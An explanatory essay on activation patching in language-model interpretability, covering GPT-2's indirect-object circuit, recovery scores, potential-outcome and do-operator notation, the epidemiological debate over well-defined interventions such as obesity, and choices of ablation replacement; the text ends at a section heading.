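# What makes an activation patching experiment well defined and informative

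## How activation patching works

Activation patching is an experimental method for finding which internal parts of a neural network affect its output. A researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites part of its internal activity with a different value, lets the run finish and records how the output changes. The replacement value usually comes from running the same network on a slightly different input. If the output changes, the overwritten part affects it. Repeating this over hundreds of parts shows which ones matter for a chosen behaviour.

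Activation patching is a method from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does in terms of its internal parts. Researchers adapted it around 2020 from causal mediation analysis, a family of statistical techniques for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Its use spread quickly, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls patching and its derivatives the field's de facto standard for deciding which components are causally responsible for a network's behavior.

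"Causal tracing", "resample ablation" and "interchange intervention" are all names for roughly the same thing. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, but note that others use "activation patching" more loosely, for almost any overwriting of an activation. The looser usage is common enough to keep, and under it an activation patch can insert any value. An interchange intervention is then the most common kind of patch, in which the inserted value is the one the same component produced on another prompt.

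### How a transformer adds things up

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called an embedding. Each token position then has its own running vector, the residual stream, which the model passes through a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head copies information into the current position from a weighted mixture of the positions up to that one. An MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability of being the next token.

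For patching, the important fact is that these components add. A head does not hand the next layer a fresh vector in place of the one it received. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as simply the sum of the original embedding and the output of every earlier layer, with the heads in a layer working in parallel and each adding its own contribution. At any one position, then:

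final stream = embedding + outputs of all the heads + outputs of all the MLPs

Whatever a component adds to the stream stays there unless a later component cancels it, so information always has a way around any single component. For example, layer 9 reads a sum that includes the embedding, the outputs of all earlier layers and the output of each head in layer 8. If a researcher overwrites the output of one layer 8 head, the other terms reach layer 9 unchanged. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that this holds for every component of every transformer, because the skip connection (the path that carries the stream past each layer) is part of the design.

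Replacing the whole residual stream between two layers, at every position, with its values from another run would leave no path around the patch, but it would locate nothing. The later layers would receive exactly what they received in the other run, so any transformer would reproduce that run's output, whatever its workings. Useful patches are smaller, and they create a hybrid state in which part of the network's activity comes from one run and the rest from another.

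### The indirect-object task

Most readers would expect "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A simple rule gives this answer, which is to list the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) named this task indirect object identification and set out to explain how GPT-2 small performs it. GPT-2 small is a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. It is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use it to test methods, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same model and task.

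Wang and colleagues measured the model's performance by the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Across 100,000 sentences generated from templates, the difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives two reasons for measuring the difference in logits. First, the difference cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a mechanism that works out that a name should come next. Second, the final logits are close to a linear function of the residual stream, which is itself a sum, so a component can easily raise or lower the logit difference by a fixed amount. The effect on probabilities is less consistent, since adding 2 to a logit might raise the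 probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour backwards from the output to a circuit, meaning a subset of components responsible for the task, made up of 26 heads. Their main tool was path patching, a variant in which the patched activation affects only a chosen target downstream. Three groups of heads will matter most. (Heads go by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is a head in the tenth layer.)

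The Name Mover Heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend mostly to "Mary" at the final position and copy it to the output. Tests other than patching also support the copying claim. When Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at a name token through these heads' weights, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which works out what a head does from its weights, also classifies all three as name-copying heads.

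The Name Movers select "Mary" because of the S-Inhibition Heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). The "S" stands for the subject, John. These heads attend to the second "John", where earlier heads have recorded that the name is repeated, and write a signal that shifts the Name Movers' attention away from John. When that signal was patched out, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

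To check that they had not missed any copies of the Name Mover Heads, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, replacing their activations with averages from sentences with three unrelated names. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the Name Movers' role, and the researchers labeled the eight with the largest direct influence Backup Name Mover Heads. Before the knockout, only four of the eight looked much like Name Movers; one of the others seemed to track the subject of the clause and copy "John". Wang and colleagues guess that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that disables parts of the network at random, but did not test this.

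### Running the experiment

A patching experiment begins with a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, an altered version that does not. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, corrupt the indirect-object sentence by replacing the second "John" with "Mary". This gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" and changes the right answer to "John". The two prompts have the same grammar and number of tokens, so each position in one corresponds to a position in the other.

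Suppose the component of interest is head 9.9. The procedure is then:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the output of head 9.9.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches head 9.9, discard the head's output and insert the stored one. Let the later layers compute as usual from the altered stream.
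4. Compare the logit difference from step 3 with the one from step 2.

In the corrupted run, head 9.9 should be copying "John". The stored output favours "Mary", so inserting it should raise the logit difference. Patching from clean to corrupted in this way is called denoising. In noising, the researcher stores the head's output on the corrupted prompt, inserts it into the clean run and measures how much of the preference for "Mary" disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two methods estimate different quantities, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that they are not mirror images.

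The choice of corrupted prompt largely determines what patching can detect, because patching only picks up activity that differs between the two prompts. In the pair above, both sentences are in English, call for a name next and repeat a name. A head that responds only to these shared features would produce nearly the same output on either prompt, so patching it would have almost no effect. Finding the components that detect whether any name is repeated would require a different corruption, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) states that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

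### Scoring the result

A raw change in logit difference is hard to compare across prompts, so researchers usually rescale it. The normalised recovery score is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the logit difference in that run. A patch that changes nothing in the corrupted run scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean behaviour scores 1.

Suppose the clean logit difference is 3.5, close to the average that Wang and colleagues measured. The corrupted prompt is an ordinary sentence of the same type with "John" as its answer, so its logit difference, still calculated as "Mary" minus "John", should be about −3.5.

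| Run | Prompt | Output of head 9.9 taken from | Logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | 3.5 | 1 |
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | −3.5 | 0 |
| Denoised | corrupted | clean | −0.7 | 0.4 |
| Noised | clean | corrupted | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The denoised run scores (−0.7 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 2.8 / 7 = 0.4. The noised run keeps 0.7 of the behaviour, so noising removes 0.3. Both scores are correct, even though the same head scores slightly differently in each direction.

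*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that recovery scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, because a patch may overshoot the clean behaviour or push the model in the wrong direction. GPT-2 small has two heads, the Negative Name Movers, that reliably push the model away from the right answer. A score in the middle of the range can also mislead. Suppose a patch damages the model so much that it no longer prefers either name. The logit difference is then 0, and in the example above the recovery score is 0.5, although the patch has restored no information about Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive and recommend looking at the two logits separately.

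Researchers usually sweep over all of a model's components, and sometimes over positions and prompt pairs as well. Zhang and Nanda did this for the indirect-object task, denoising each head in GPT-2 small separately over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Using the corruption described above and measuring the logit difference, they detected three of the four S-Inhibition Heads but only one of the three Name Movers. They concluded that finding the whole circuit had required both path patching and much manual inspection. A low score in a sweep is therefore weak evidence that a component has no role.

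### A patch in causal notation

Two notations from the study of causation make it easier to say exactly what a patch does.

Potential outcomes are standard in epidemiology. Hernán and Robins's *Causal Inference* (2024) introduces them with a patient called Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. Y(x) is the outcome Zeus would have if his treatment were x, where x = 1 means a transplant, x = 0 means none, and Y = 1 means death. If Zeus would have lived without the transplant, then Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0. Because these values differ, the transplant had a causal effect on him. In real life, nobody sees both values. Zeus had the transplant, so Y(0) is unobserved.

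The do-operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It applies to a model of a system in which each variable has an equation that computes it from its causes. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines do(X = x) as replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving every other equation unchanged. This is different from observing that X equals x. If a researcher collected all the prompts on which head 9.9 happened to produce a certain output, those prompts would be alike in other ways too, and any of those similarities might explain what the model did next. When the researcher sets the output directly, the head's usual causes no longer determine it.

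A transformer already is a set of equations, and researchers know all of them. Let a be the clean prompt and a′ the corrupted one. Let M be the component and M(a) the activation it produces on a. Write Y(a) for the logit difference in an ordinary run on a, and Y(a, m) for the logit difference when the model runs on a with M set to the value m. Then:

| | Potential outcome | With the do-operator | Effect of the patch |
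|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y on prompt a under do(M = M(a′)) | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) |
| Denoising | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y on prompt a′ under do(M = M(a)) | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) |

With the invented numbers for head 9.9, the noising effect is 3.5 − 1.4 = 2.1 and the denoising effect is −0.7 + 3.5 = 2.8. In the language of potential outcomes, the model running on a particular prompt is the patient and an activation is the treatment. Inserting a component's own activation changes nothing, so checking that Y(a, M(a)) = Y(a) is a useful test of the code. The notations for potential outcomes and do-interventions are not always interchangeable, and *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions* (2023) examines the conditions under which they are. They are interchangeable for a network, because the potential outcome is whatever the edited program computes.

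The problem in the Zeus example also doesn't arise for the network, because a researcher can compute both Y(a) and Y(a, M(a′)) for the same prompt, as often as she likes. Geiger and colleagues contrast neural networks with weather, brains and economies, because researchers can measure and manipulate a neural network's smallest variables with perfect precision.

### Two questions about any patch

A patch overwrites one activation and edits nothing else, so any resulting change in the output must be due to that edit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the technique as a way to make "definitive causal claims", which is fair for the edited run. But researchers generally want to conclude something broader, for instance that head 9.9 is responsible for naming Mary. Whether the measurement supports that conclusion depends on two further questions.

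Hernán and Robins call "the causal effect of aspirin" meaningless until someone specifies what is being compared, such as 150 mg by mouth daily for five years against no aspirin. Even "the effect of a heart transplant" may lack a single answer, if the patient would survive under one surgeon and die under another. "The effect of head 9.9" is ambiguous in the same way. Removing the head could mean replacing its activation with zero, an average or an activation from another sentence, and these may give different results. The intervention do(M = m) is definite once m is a particular vector and the prompt is fixed.

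A patching experiment can give a precise result that mostly reflects the unusual state the patch created, rather than the model's ordinary computation. In a patched run, one head's output comes from one sentence and the rest of the activity comes from another. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists among the hazards of patching that the inserted value may be incompatible with its new context, and it may be that no real sentence ever produces that combination. For example, replacing the three Name Mover heads' outputs with one specified set of averages lowered the logit difference by 5%. This does not mean that the Name Movers contribute 5% of the behaviour in an ordinary run, because the backup heads compensated only once the Name Movers were removed.

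## Well-defined interventions: the dispute over obesity and mortality

Since 2008, epidemiologists have argued about whether "the effect of obesity on mortality" refers to a single quantity. A person can stop being obese by eating less, exercising more, having surgery or falling ill, and these may have quite different effects on life expectancy. A researcher who wants to know "the effect of head 9.9" has a similar problem, because there are several ways to remove an attention head. The obesity case is easier to picture, and epidemiologists have worked out more carefully what can go wrong.

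### Consistency

The dispute turns on an assumption called consistency, which connects potential outcomes to data. Take a person whose actual treatment value is X and whose actual outcome is Y. Consistency requires that

if X = x, then Y = Y(x)

In words, someone who received treatment x has the outcome she would have had if a researcher had given her x. This condition implies, for example, that if a woman takes aspirin and dies, her outcome under aspirin is death. *Causal Inference* calls the condition deceptively simple and divides it into two parts. First, Y(x) must have a definite value, which requires specifying x in enough detail. Second, the people recorded in the data as X = x must have received the treatment that the researcher specified.

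Y(x) lacks a definite value when the treatment comes in versions that work differently. Write Y(x, k) for a person's outcome if method k brings about the value x. Then Y(x) has one value only if

Y(x, k) = Y(x, k′) for every pair of methods k and k′

Epidemiologists call this treatment-variation irrelevance. Hernán and Robins show how it can fail with an example in which Zeus gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. If he gains the weight by exercising less, he dies of a heart attack at 49. If he gains it by eating more, he has no fatal heart attack before 50. So Y(20 kg, less exercise) is death, Y(20 kg, more food) is survival, and Y(20 kg) could be either. A weight-loss pill does not raise this difficulty, because giving Zeus a pill does not require changing his diet or exercise.

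The link to the data can fail even when the treatment is clear. Suppose a study specifies heart transplants by surgeons who have performed at least ten in the last five years, but every surgeon in the records has performed between five and nine. Nobody received the specified treatment, so no recorded outcome can be used as Y(x). Hernán and Robins attribute this to a lack of positivity, the condition that every treatment value being compared has some chance of occurring.

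Randomisation does not remove the problem of versions. Hernán and Robins imagine two randomised trials of the same operation, with identical populations and protocols that do not specify how to match patients with surgeons. Doctors in the first trial send high-risk patients to experienced surgeons, and almost nobody dies. Doctors in the second ignore experience when assigning patients, and many high-risk patients die. Each trial correctly measures the effect of the version its doctors carried out, but the versions differ because the protocol left the matching open.

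### Hernán and Taubman's argument

Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman, of Harvard's School of Public Health, applied this reasoning to obesity in a 2008 article. Studies of obesity usually rely on body mass index (BMI), a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres, and by the traditional definition a BMI of 30 or more is obese. The argument runs roughly as follows:

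1. A person's BMI changes only by way of something else, such as diet, exercise, surgery or illness.
2. These things also affect mortality in ways that have nothing to do with BMI, so two methods that bring the same person to the same BMI can leave that person with different chances of dying.
3. An observational study records people's BMIs but not how each of them came to have that BMI.
4. Therefore "the outcome this person would have had with a BMI of 20" has no definite value, and neither does any comparison that includes it.

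The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is hard to deny. Exercise is good for the heart even in people who lose no weight, and a cancer that makes someone thin is dangerous for reasons other than the thinness. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, quote a finding that "unintentional or ill-defined" weight loss was associated with an excess risk of 22 to 39%. Few people would conclude that the weight loss itself was harmful, because illness is such an obvious explanation.

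Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* restates the argument with two imaginary trials that reduce obesity, one through exercise and the other through diet. Hernán and Taubman would expect fewer deaths in the exercise trial. They think it is a bad question to ask which trial gives the effect of obesity, and that researchers who want to inform policy may do better to study "modifiable lifestyle behaviors". Hernán still lists the effect of obesity on mortality among the questions that people take for granted but that "aren't good scientific questions".

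*Paper 1*, a set of notes on the article, describes two options for an analyst who still wants a single number. The analyst can assume that every way of changing BMI has the same effect on mortality, which contradicts premise 2. Or the analyst can interpret the number as the effect of a complicated intervention that changes the causes of BMI among obese people until those causes have the same distribution as among everyone else. That gives the number a meaning, but probably nobody could carry out the intervention.

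### How far to specify a treatment

Hernán's 2016 article "Does Water Kill?" discusses at length how much detail is enough to define an intervention, if "a BMI of 20" is too vague. Its title is the kind of question he objects to. Drinking clean water keeps people alive, but drinking from a contaminated well or falling into it can kill them, so the question has no answer until someone specifies the kind of water and how people are exposed to it.

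*Causal Inference* recommends specifying an intervention until "no meaningful vagueness remains". A study of exercise should specify the duration, frequency, intensity and type of exercise, and how people would otherwise spend the time. It need not specify whether they run clockwise or anticlockwise around the park, because scientists agree that the direction makes no difference to the outcome.

Hernán and Robins acknowledge that nobody can be sure of having reached this point. Experts decide from what they currently know, and they may be wrong. If someone discovered that leaning to the right while running is harmful, old studies of "running" would look vague because they didn't specify which way people leaned. On this view, being well defined is a matter of degree and depends partly on current knowledge.

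Whether obesity is a precise enough variable also depends on the outcome. It can be too vague for a study of heart attacks but precise enough for a study of whether obesity reduces a job applicant's chance of an interview, when the employer has seen only a résumé and a photograph. How the applicant gained the weight may be irrelevant in the hiring study, since the employer responds only to the applicant's appearance.

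Specifying a treatment in more detail has two drawbacks. First, as Daniel and colleagues acknowledge, it becomes more likely that some groups in the data contain nobody who received the treatment. Second, the question may change. Hernán and Robins say that once a researcher has specified when and how people's weight changes, the study measures the effect of those procedures rather than the effect of obesity. They regard this as progress, but their critics think it abandons the original question.

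### One total, two mixtures

Diet and exercise are problematic ways to intervene on BMI because they also have other effects. Some variables would be problematic to intervene on even if a doctor could change them without side effects. Dong's example, from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, is total cholesterol. Its two main components are low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which raises the risk of heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which protects against it.

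Suppose a patient's risk of heart disease, in percent, is (LDL − HDL) / 10, with both measured in milligrams per decilitre. This invented formula is far too simple, but it correctly has risk rising with LDL and falling with HDL. The patient's total cholesterol is 240, and her doctor wants to bring it down to 200.

| | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 180 | 60 | 240 | 12% |
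| Lower LDL only | 140 | 60 | 200 | 8% |
| Lower HDL only | 180 | 20 | 200 | 16% |
| Lower both equally | 160 | 40 | 200 | 12% |

Lowering total cholesterol by 40 can therefore reduce the risk by four percentage points, raise it by four or leave it unchanged. A randomised trial would not settle the matter, because two flawless trials could find opposite effects. If a diet lowered only LDL in three quarters of such patients and only HDL in the rest, their average risk would be 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 16 = 10%, an apparent benefit of two points. A diet with the opposite pattern would give 14%, an apparent harm of two points.

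A little algebra shows when a total is safe to use. Let the risk be αL + βH, where L is LDL, H is HDL and the total is T = L + H. Substituting L = T − H gives

risk = αT + (β − α)H

Fixing T determines the risk only if the second term vanishes for every H, which requires α = β. So a sum has a definite effect only when a unit of each component has the same effect. LDL and HDL are far from meeting this condition because their effects have opposite signs.

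The usual statistical remedies don't help. There is no confounder to adjust for, and holding HDL fixed while changing total cholesterol amounts to changing LDL. Dong proposes dropping total cholesterol and using LDL and HDL as separate causes, which requires knowing about them. Dong imagines researchers in the 1950s who did not know what total cholesterol was made of and would have seen only that studies of it kept disagreeing.

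### Pearl's reply

Judea Pearl, who introduced the do-operator, thinks that Hernán and Taubman confuse a cause with the tools used to change it. In his reply, *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), he points out that do(obesity = x) does not mention diet or exercise. It replaces whatever normally determines obesity with the value x and leaves intact every process that responds to obesity. A diet is a different intervention, do(diet = z), and the two can have different effects without either being vague.

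Pearl also argues that consistency is a theorem in a model made of equations, not an assumption that could fail. Y(x) is defined as the value of Y after the equation for X is replaced by the constant x. If X already equals x for some person, the values that solve the original equations also solve the edited ones, so Y = Y(x). This is why inserting a component's own activation into a network changes nothing. *Causal Inference* notes that philosophers who define counterfactuals by the closest possible world do not need to assume consistency either, because the closest world to the actual one is itself.

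Several of Pearl's examples are persuasive. No law or school programme can directly stop people smoking, but researchers still want to know the effect of smoking on cancer, because it is a stable biological fact that carries over from one country to another. If smoking had no effect on cancer, a cigarette tax could not prevent cancer by reducing smoking, and nobody would need to study each tax separately to learn this. Air pressure changes only when the volume, temperature or amount of gas changes, and each of these has its own side effects, yet people talk sensibly about how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. Pearl adds that blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ by Hernán and Taubman's standard.

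Pearl illustrates do(obesity = x) with an imaginary experimenter called Lady Nature, who can increase the fat content of a particular muscle by 1% and change nothing else. No doctor can do this, but a researcher can intervene on a neural network in a very similar way by patching it.

This is a good answer to the objection about side effects, but it does not help with total cholesterol. The theorem applies once a model contains an equation that takes X and returns a single value of Y, and no correct equation returns a patient's risk of heart disease from total cholesterol alone. Even an intervention that set the total to exactly 200 would have to use some particular mixture of cholesterol types. Setting total cholesterol to 200 is therefore only a partly specified instruction, like "paint the wall red or blue." Pearl says that such instructions produce a range of values unless someone adds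 further assumptions.

BMI may be one too. Pearl concedes that BMI is only a coarse proxy for obesity, which researchers should ideally describe with a list of factors, and then assumes that they can model the joint effect of those factors. His argument relies heavily on that assumption. Two people with a BMI of 28 may carry very different amounts of fat and muscle. If their risks differ as a result, do(BMI = 28) has no single effect, even if someone sets BMI to exactly 28.

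### The restricted potential outcomes approach

Hernán and Taubman were extending an older idea. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation" and argued that only treatments can be causes. Dong explains that an experimenter can define and change a treatment, such as a drug or a diet, independently of the person who receives it. An attribute, such as race or obesity, is part of what the person is like, and changing it means changing other things about the person. Dong finds Holland's view much too restrictive, because mass and chemical composition are attributes and scientists measure their effects all the time. Hernán and Robins are less strict than Holland's slogan suggests, since they accept that an intervention can be well-defined before anyone can perform it, as changing a genetic variant was before the invention of gene editing.

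By the mid-2010s some epidemiologists worried that a narrow version of this idea was coming to dominate their field. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, called it the restricted potential outcomes approach. They described it as holding that a causal claim is well defined only if it comes with a well-specified intervention, and that epidemiologists should make only such claims. They also thought that in practice its supporters considered only interventions that people could carry out.

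Their main objection is that many ordinary causes fall outside these limits. Heat waves cause deaths and mutations cause drug resistance, though nobody can prevent a heat wave. The limits also change over time. Doctors regarded high cholesterol as a cause of heart disease long before statins gave them an effective way to lower it. If they had waited for a feasible intervention before calling it a cause, they might not have looked for one. Vandenbroucke and colleagues would prefer epidemiologists to use many kinds of evidence and more than one theory of causation, as they did when they established that smoking causes lung cancer.

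Obesity, high blood pressure and the BRCA1 and BRCA2 gene variants are central cases in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*. If such states cannot be causes, epidemiologists will end up studying only interventions instead of the causes of disease. By Hernán and Taubman's reasoning, nobody could attribute 100,000 deaths a year to obesity without naming a particular way of reducing it.

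Tyler VanderWeele, Hernán and two colleagues replied in a letter that this was a straw man, because they required interventions to be well-defined but not necessarily humanly feasible. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors' Reply to* VanderWeele and other correspondents, welcomed the clarification but asked what an intervention is. Hernán and Taubman had treated an hour of physical exercise a day as well-defined. Broadbent and colleagues could not see why this was any better specified than having a BMI of 25 instead of 35, since different kinds of exercise affect the body so differently. They asked why, if an intervention is just a precise adjustment to some other variable, such as exercise, we could not imagine a precise adjustment to obesity itself.

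This objection is fair. Behaviours are not automatically more definite than bodily states, and *Causal Inference* itself calls for much more detail about exercise than "an hour a day". But the argument shows that exercise and obesity have to pass the same test, not that obesity passes it.

Daniel and colleagues defended the formal approach the following year. They argued that "sufficient specificity is the ideal, and not feasibility", and that a causal estimate applies to any hypothetical intervention that is non-invasive. An intervention that sets everyone's exposure to x is non-invasive if it would not change the outcome of anyone who already has exposure x. A programme that brought everyone to a BMI of 22 through diet and compulsory daily exercise would fail this test if people already at 22 also had to exercise, eating more to keep their weight steady, because the exercise could change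 their health.

They add that a weaker condition is often enough. Individual outcomes may change, provided that the average outcome stays the same among people who have exposure x and are alike on the confounders. Under this and the usual conditions, an observational estimate for obesity is meaningful because it describes a hypothetical intervention with a random element that shifts many obesity-related exposures at once. Daniel and colleagues consider the result of limited value for immediate policy but relevant to scientific understanding. They also cite work that estimates how many intensive-care patients would have died if none had caught an infection in hospital. The researchers wanted to know how much harm the infections do, even though no known measure could prevent every infection and any real measure would probably have other effects.

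Daniel and colleagues also separate two claims that the dispute had confused. The first, "Obesity is a cause of death", means only that obesity has some effect. The second, "Obesity raises the risk of death by 20%", gives the size of the effect, which readers cannot interpret without knowing exactly what is being compared. Daniel and colleagues suspect that philosophers mostly care about the first kind of claim and epidemiologists about the second. The cholesterol example supports the distinction. It would be odd to deny that cholesterol has anything to do with heart disease, but no single number describes what happens when total cholesterol falls by 40.

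By this stage the two camps were not far apart. Broadbent and colleagues said they would have little quarrel with someone who accepted that obesity and race can be causes but chose to work on easier cases first. But they rejected the claim, which they found in Hernán and Taubman, that causal effects "cannot be defined, much less computed" without well-defined interventions. More recently, *Inconsistent consistency* (Eisenberg-Guyot, Kezios and colleagues, 2025) examined the consistency assumption's place in applied research.

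### Is the assumption necessary at all?

In 2026 the epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman told the American Causal Inference Conference that a closely related assumption, the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), is "mostly not necessary" for valid causal inference. The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the talk approvingly on his blog that June, in *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez*.

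In his post, Gelman divides SUTVA into two assumptions. The first is that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else's outcome. This is false of vaccines, for example, but Gelman agrees with Spiegelman that researchers can now model such spillovers directly. The second is that potential outcomes are deterministic, so that a given person under a given treatment would certainly live or certainly die. Spiegelman and Gelman both regard real outcomes as partly random.

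A commenter objected that consistency involves more than determinism. It also requires that hidden versions of a treatment make no difference, and that outcomes have the same distribution whether they arise naturally or from an intervention. The commenter is right, and Pearl likewise describes consistency as part of SUTVA as Donald Rubin formulated it. The omission matters here because allowing for randomness does not solve the problem of versions. The risks in the cholesterol table are already probabilities, and a total of 200 still corresponds to a risk of 8%, 12% or 16%, depending on the mixture. Spiegelman's points about spillovers and randomness can therefore be correct without weakening Hernán and Taubman's argument.

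### Two ways for an intervention to fail

Dong points out that the term "ill-defined" has covered two different failures. On Dong's account, an intervention on X is well-defined for studying Y if it meets two conditions. First, the effect of X on Y must be reasonably determinate under ideal interventions, which, roughly, change X and affect Y only through X. Second, researchers must be able to work out that effect from the intervention they actually have.

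Total cholesterol fails the condition that there be a single effect to find, because even an ideal intervention on it leaves the mixture of cholesterol types open. Diet and exercise, as interventions on obesity, threaten only the condition that the effect can be worked out. Philosophers call such interventions ham-handed or fat-handed because they affect the outcome through some path besides the variable of interest. Two studies that use them can disagree about obesity even if obesity has the same effect in both.

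An example with invented figures shows how. Suppose that an exercise programme and a diet each bring a group of people from a BMI of 35 to 25, that we know from other studies how much each would reduce mortality in people whose BMI stayed the same, and that the effects add up.

| | Total fall in mortality | Fall not due to BMI | Fall due to BMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 8 points | 4 points | 4 points |
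| Diet | 5 points | 1 point | 4 points |

The studies report 8 and 5, but subtracting the side effects leaves 4 in both. The apparent violation of consistency therefore does not come from a problem with BMI as a cause. If the remainders had been 4 and 2, and the side-effect estimates were sound, the more likely explanation would be that BMI itself groups different things together. Side effects do not cause the disagreement over total cholesterol, so no similar subtraction is possible there.

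Dong describes corrections like this as theoretical possibilities, and in practice the data they need may not exist. In that case, Hernán and Taubman would be justified in calling interventions on obesity ill-defined for that study. But Dong thinks nothing in their article shows that the effect of obesity itself is indeterminate. Whether it is depends on how fat tissue causes disease, which is a question for physiologists. Dong seems right about this, although BMI, which does not distinguish fat from muscle, could easily fail in both ways.

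When side effects are the problem, researchers can keep the variable and look for a better intervention or a correction, but when the effect is indeterminate, they should consider replacing the variable, as with LDL and HDL. Sometimes even that is impossible, because people disagree about what the variable is. Dong's example is race, where an intervention might mean changing someone's genes, upbringing or ancestry, depending on which theory of race is correct.

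Replacing a coarse variable is not always worth it, however. Coarse variables are easier to measure and support more general claims, and a little indeterminacy may be tolerable. For example, two ecosystems with the same biodiversity can differ in how their species interact, and so in how stable they are. Dong suggests that biodiversity can still count as a cause of stability if we compare ecosystems whose species interact in roughly similar ways.

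Patching avoids one of these failures more easily than medicine does. A researcher can overwrite the whole output of head 9.9 directly, without anything like a diet or an exercise programme, and the new value can affect the model's answer only through that output. So if two ways of removing the head give different results, the difference probably doesn't come from side effects of the interventions. More likely, "removed", like "a total of 200", covers several different states, which affect the rest of the model differently.

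## What it means to remove a component

A researcher cannot simply take head 9.9 out of a running model. The model adds every head's output to the residual stream, so something has to occupy that slot, even if it is only a row of zeros. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, points out that a transformer has "no null value" for a component's output, which means that every ablation inserts some value or other. This creates a problem of consistency:

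1. Setting the head's output to a stated vector m is one exact operation. On a given prompt a, the result Y(a, m) has a single value, because the later layers receive the same inputs however the code puts m there.
2. Researchers usually want to conclude something about "removing the head" or "erasing the fact", and these phrases do not name a vector.
3. Many vectors could count as removal, and they can give different values of Y(a, m).
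4. Therefore "the effect of removing head 9.9" has no definite value until someone names the replacement.

Premise 3 is an empirical claim. If every reasonable replacement gave the same result, researchers would not need to specify which one they used.

### What to put in its place

Zero ablation, the simplest choice, replaces the component's activation with zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero is not a special value for the model. A head's output might stay close to the same value on every prompt, and that value might be far from zero.

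Mean ablation replaces the component's activation with its average over a chosen set of prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's activation on one other prompt, which the researcher draws at random or writes as a corrupted version of the original. With a corrupted prompt, resample ablation is the same as noising.

In Gaussian-noise ablation, the researcher adds large random numbers to the input embeddings of key words, such as the second "John", and the model computes every later activation from these noisy embeddings. The researcher then usually denoises one component at a time.

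Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed a fifth method, which inserts whichever constant vector does the least damage.

| Ablation | Replacement | What the loss of performance measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | zeros | the cost of losing everything the component writes, including anything that is the same on every prompt |
| Mean | average over a set of prompts | the cost of losing whatever varies within that set |
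| Resample | activation from another prompt | the cost of having the other prompt's information instead |
| Gaussian noise | activation computed from noisy embeddings | the cost of obscuring certain words |
| Optimal | the least damaging constant | the lowest possible cost of doing without information about the prompt |

Li and Janson distinguish total from partial ablation. In a total ablation, the replacement does not depend on the prompt, so the component no longer carries any information about it. Zero, mean and optimal ablation are total, as is resampling from a random prompt. A partial ablation leaves some of that information in place, for example by adding noise to the activation or patching from a corrupted prompt that shares most of its words with the original.

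Even the terms "mean ablation" and "zero ablation" leave some details unspecified. The prompts in the indirect-object dataset differ in length, so the average at the last position may come from only the longest prompt and would then identify that prompt. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling the later positions. When they zero a head, they don't change its output at the first position, because that position always holds the same padding token. Another team could reasonably zero that position too and still call the method zero ablation.

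### A head that always outputs about 5

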